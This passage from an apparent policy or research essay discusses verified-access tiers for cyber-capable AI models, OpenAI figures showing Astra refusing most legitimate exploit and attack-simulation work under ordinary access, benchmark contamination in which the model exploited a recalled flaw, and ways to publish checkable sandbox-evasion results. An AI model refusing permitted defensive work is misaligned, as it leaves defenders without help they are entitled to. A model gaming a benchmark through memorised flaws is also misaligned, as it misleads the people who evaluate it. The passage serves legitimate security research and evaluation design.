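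Verified access is meant to lift these limits for defenders. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everybody, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that Google also reserves its most cyber-capable configuration for a separate tier.

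Fortune (2026) raised the concern that Astra might refuse legitimate security work. OpenAI's figures for ordinary access and for Daybreak Blue, the version for verified defenders, show how much verification matters.

| Task | Astra, ordinary access | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a program that proves a flaw is exploitable | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Simulating an attack to test defences | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

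The model is almost useless to unverified defenders for these two tasks. Verified users also complete all of OpenAI's test tasks in finding, analysing and patching flaws. But they get a full answer to only 3.5% of requests in a separate set covering arbitrary cyber work, so verification does not remove all the limits.

Requiring verified access most hurts people who have not applied in advance. Mowshowitz was surprised that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had apparently tried to respond to an attack with the ordinary commercial version of Claude. A small company or an independent researcher may learn only during an emergency that they need verified access. Verified accounts are also attractive to thieves, and OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

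### Publishing results that others can check

Releasing evasive programs, or the requests that produced them, makes results easy to check but may also help attackers. It can make later tests less reliable too. ExploitBench uses publicly known flaws, and OpenAI saw Astra fail to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeed with a different one it recalled. Astra scored 100%, which OpenAI believes may be inflated, so the company built a second version of the test from flaws that became public after the model's training data ended. A published set of evasive programs would likewise lose its value as a test once sandbox developers had studied it, as they can already study Pafish and al-khaser.

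Researchers can safely publish most of what a reader needs to check a bypass rate, including the counts for each step and a spreadsheet that lists every program's control run and its verdict from each sandbox. They can link variants of the same idea with a code number, so they need to describe the techniques only in broad classes. Irregular already does something similar in less detail. It publishes success rates by level of difficulty and describes the underlying flaws only in general terms.

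A spreadsheet cannot prove that the programs exist or that the researchers reported every result. The researchers can partly address this by publishing a hash of the whole collection before the test. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the files change, so an outsider who later inspects the collection can confirm that nobody has added or removed programs. The researchers should hash the archive as a whole, together with some random data, because hashes of individual files would let people search for copies on malware-sharing services.

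An independent laboratory could then rerun a random selection of the tests under a confidentiality agreement. If 50 results all match the published ones, the Wilson interval for the share of wrong results in the collection runs from 0% to about 7%. Rerunning a selection is much less work than repeating the study, but the laboratory has to either do it before the vendors update their sandboxes or use saved copies of the old versions.

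Naming the sandboxes is a harder decision. OpenAI and Irregular report flaws to the affected software makers and withhold details while systems may still be vulnerable. Evasion researchers can do the same by giving each vendor its own results and the relevant samples, calling the products A to E in the first publication, and naming them after an agreed date. Customers then have to wait for information that might affect what they buy, and the rate will describe an old version when they get it. Retesting on the agreed date with programs the vendors have not seen would show whether they had fixed the underlying weakness or only made their products recognise the samples.
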